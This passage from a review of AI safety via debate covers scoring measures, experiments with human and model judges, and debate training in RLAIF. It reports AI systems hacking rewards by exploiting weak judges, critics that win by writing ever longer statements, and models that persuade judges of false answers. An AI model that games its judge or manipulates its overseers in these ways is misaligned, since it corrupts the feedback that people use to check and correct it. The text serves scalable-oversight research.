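Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an expert has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the corresponding probability for the false answer. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. When *p*(true) − *p*(false) is positive, the judge is more likely to agree with an expert who argues for the true answer, and when it is zero, the expert has no reason to prefer the truth.

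In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two runs are the same debate. Whichever debater counts as the expert, the other argues for the opposite answer, and the judge reads the same transcript. So *p*(false) = 1 − *p*(true), and the measure becomes:

log *p*(true) − log(1 − *p*(true)) = log [*p*(true) ÷ (1 − *p*(true))]

This is the judge's log-odds on the correct answer, so the new measure tracks how well the judge does in debate. It can differ greatly from accuracy in consultancy.

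We can apply it to the 100-question example by treating the shares of verdicts as the judge's probabilities and using natural logarithms. The dishonest consultant wins half the time, so *p*(false) is 0.5.

| Protocol | *p*(true) | *p*(false) | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Consultancy | 0.9 | 0.5 | log 1.8 ≈ 0.59 |
| Blind trust | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the consultant argued for the right answer 88% of the time instead of half the time, judge accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. The agent score difference stays at 0.59 because it does not depend on how often the consultant chooses the truth, so using it avoids the question of which split is fair. The agent score difference also makes direct answering a usable baseline for hidden-text tasks, because there the expert is rewarded only for agreeing with what the judge already believes, and a judge at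 50% gives the expert no incentive to be honest.

The logarithmic version can still give a high score to a useless protocol. If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 2% after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 0.2% after hearing the case for that one, the difference is log 10 ≈ 2.30. This is well above the score of the debate in the example, even though neither case convinced the judge. In their experiments, Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a score based on squared errors, mainly to avoid infinite values, and this also gives such cases a score close to zero. On their scale, which runs from −2 to 2, the example's debate would score 1.2.

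The test of the measure used 100 school arithmetic problems and one judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The experts were three stronger models, some of which could use a calculator. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and direct answering scored 1.24. A protocol in which the judge read a single argument without asking questions scored 1.23. Consultancy with questions scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

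Debate's modest lead over direct answering corresponds to the judge giving the correct answer an average probability of about 85% after a simultaneous debate, compared with 81% alone. The researchers suggest that consultancy did so badly because questioning the expert exposed the judge to manipulation. But the consultants also had different instructions from the experts who gave a single argument, and were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge, so the prompts may explain part of the gap.

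A more basic weakness is that the measure requires models that lie convincingly when told to. If they lie badly, *p*(false) is too low and the protocol appears to reward honesty more than it would with a skilled liar. The effect can be large, as Michael and colleagues' results with GPT-4, a poor liar, show. Judges chose the GPT-4 consultant's answer 74% of the time when it was correct and 13% when it was wrong. If those shares are treated as probabilities, the measure would rank consultancy well ahead of GPT-4 debate, with log(0.74 ÷ 0.13) ≈ 1.74 for consultancy and log(0.78 ÷ 0.22) ≈ 1.27 for debate.

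An average can also hide rare questions on which lying is highly rewarded. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could do serious harm.

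## Does the result carry over to other judges and to training?

Most of the evidence for debate so far comes from judges who had no opinion about the question and could not read the source text, and nearly all of it comes from debaters that were not trained to debate. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 changed these conditions.

### Judges with prior beliefs

People often have to judge claims that they already believe or doubt. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges with prior beliefs in five experiments with 507 people in all. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic, such as that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft.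 In the main comparison, participants chose the statement they thought was true, went through either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or a consultancy with one copy, and then chose again.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

However, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages correspond to 92 participants, so the standard error is about 5 points and the 95% confidence interval includes 50%. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, and some of its gain may have come from an unlucky start. After the sessions, the two groups were 9 points apart, with a standard error of nearly 8. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct mistaken first guesses than that it makes people reliable judges.

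As in Khan and colleagues' study, more confident participants were right more often. Among participants who had read a debate on the statements they were judging, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who reported at least 75% confidence. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another made almost no difference.

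Debate produced a smaller gain but a higher final accuracy when Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The experts were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate finished 15 points ahead of consultancy among mainstream judges. Its 5-point lead among sceptical judges was not significant (p = 0.2). The published version also covers climate change and reports leads of 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

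Judges in consultancy made most of their errors with dishonest consultants. About half of the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the wrong one. The counts in the paper imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one. The objection to forcing consultants to argue for wrong answers therefore applies here too. If those two rates stayed the same, judges would be more accurate with consultancy than with debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time.

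Debate does not remove the influence of style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical techniques aimed at common biases shifted verdicts among 369 participants by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, with mixed results. The next table shows how accurate some of the models were when the researchers gave them no starting belief.

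| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from debate, which could still mislead them. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

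The researchers then instructed the models to hold a general belief, true in half the runs and false in the rest. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. The implications for real beliefs are unclear, because the instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to give it up if the debate provided strong enough reasons, and models may balance the two differently.

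### Judges who can see the whole task

Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate often adds little to direct answering when nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions where it does help. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then marked the answer as correct or incorrect.

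The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 90 of 100 proposed answers are correct and the judge always says "correct", its accuracy is 90%. For "correct", the judge has 90 hits, 10 false alarms and no misses, so F1 is 180 ÷ 190 ≈ 0.95. For "incorrect", it has no hits, so F1 is 0. The average of the two F1 scores is about 0.47.

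The following table gives the macro-F1 for each pairing of debater and judge. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct debate verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own, according to a review of transcripts.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% |
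| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the first three, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the proposed answer, and the judge tended to check the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and judges checked less once a critic had spoken. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

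*When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gives an example of each outcome. One programming problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected totals below *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes cannot have a total of 3, because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

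In the other example, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out too. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection on the mistaken grounds that the program handled zero separately.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledged in a June 2026 update to their post that judges may have relied heavily on the critic, even where debate helped. With the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the difference, but the researchers suspect that judges often just adopted the critic's view. With the same pairing, the gain on code fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had simpler instructions, though it remained significant.

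The update added mathematics problems, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. One of the new successes was gpt-oss on mathematics, which scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. But it scored 0.750 when the judge saw the proposed solution with no further argument from either side, so debate's advantage over consultancy came mainly from avoiding the harm done by one-sided persuasion.

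A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might itself favour debate, because judges who use both verdicts more evenly tend to score higher on it. For example, if half of the answers are correct, a judge who guesses "correct" half the time scores 0.50, while one who guesses "correct" 90% of the time scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues therefore also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones. This is the kind of average Khan and colleagues used for consultancy, and both guessing judges would score 50% on it. Debate still led on balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points in the three original pairings where it had helped, so the choice of measure does not explain the result.

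The commenter also questioned whether a protocol that lets the critic agree should count as debate. Such a protocol tests whether a second opinion helps the judge, which is easier to achieve than getting the truth from two opponents who are each arguing to win.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the whole exchange or only the answer and the critic's first statement. This fits the small effect that Arnesen and colleagues found on QuALITY, even though rebuttals seemed more likely to help with errors in code.

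In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), weaker judges were right on expert-level questions only 49.2% of the time with standard debate, where opponents have fixed positions. They were right 62.1% of the time when the two experts instead tried to resolve their disagreement and could change their minds. However, the collaborative method assumes that the experts are honest, so it does not replace debate when they may be dishonest.

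### What happens during training

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Judge accuracy with untrained debaters is only a proxy for how well this would work, because training changes the arguments and answers that the judge sees. The model may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A judge could be right about most of a model's answers before training and wrong about many afterward.

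Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model replaces the human rater. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

In single-player training, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers asked the judge eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, who argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

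They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

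For example, suppose that 75 of 100 answers are correct, and that the judge accepts 70 of the correct answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its MCC is 0.58. If the model then learns to persuade the judge, so that the judge accepts 74 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 77%, but MCC falls to 0.24. Accuracy changes little because most of the answers are correct and the judge still accepts nearly all of those.

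In single-player training, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The reward kept rising, but the share of problems the model solved peaked and then declined. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and the model's accuracy remained near its peak. This stability matters most for tasks where nobody has the true answers, because developers could not tell when to stop training.

Peak accuracy was slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between single-player training and training on true answers. These figures measure how accurately the trained model solves problems, whereas earlier studies reported the judge's accuracy. They come from four debate runs, three single-player runs and one run with true answers. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable,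 so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

The result depended on limiting the length of the critic's statements. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, whatever the quality of the solution. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to reward hacking unless such rules restrain the players.

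Another experiment suggests why the critic did not do better. The researchers trained the critic on the true answers, first to classify solutions as right or wrong and then to convince the judge of the correct verdict. It learned the first task well but made slow progress on the second. This resembles the failures in Elasky and colleagues' study, where a correct objection was useless if the judge did not check it.

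Rebuttals had made no difference to untrained models' verdicts, but they helped in one part of the training study. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal from the solver kept the judge more reliable and made the solver more accurate. The rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they would keep only the solver's first answer when using the trained model. The critic may therefore argue unfairly, as long as its arguments push the solver towards correct answers. By this standard, the judge's accuracy matters only for its effect on the solver.

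In a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training made the solver more accurate even though the critic learned to exploit the judge.
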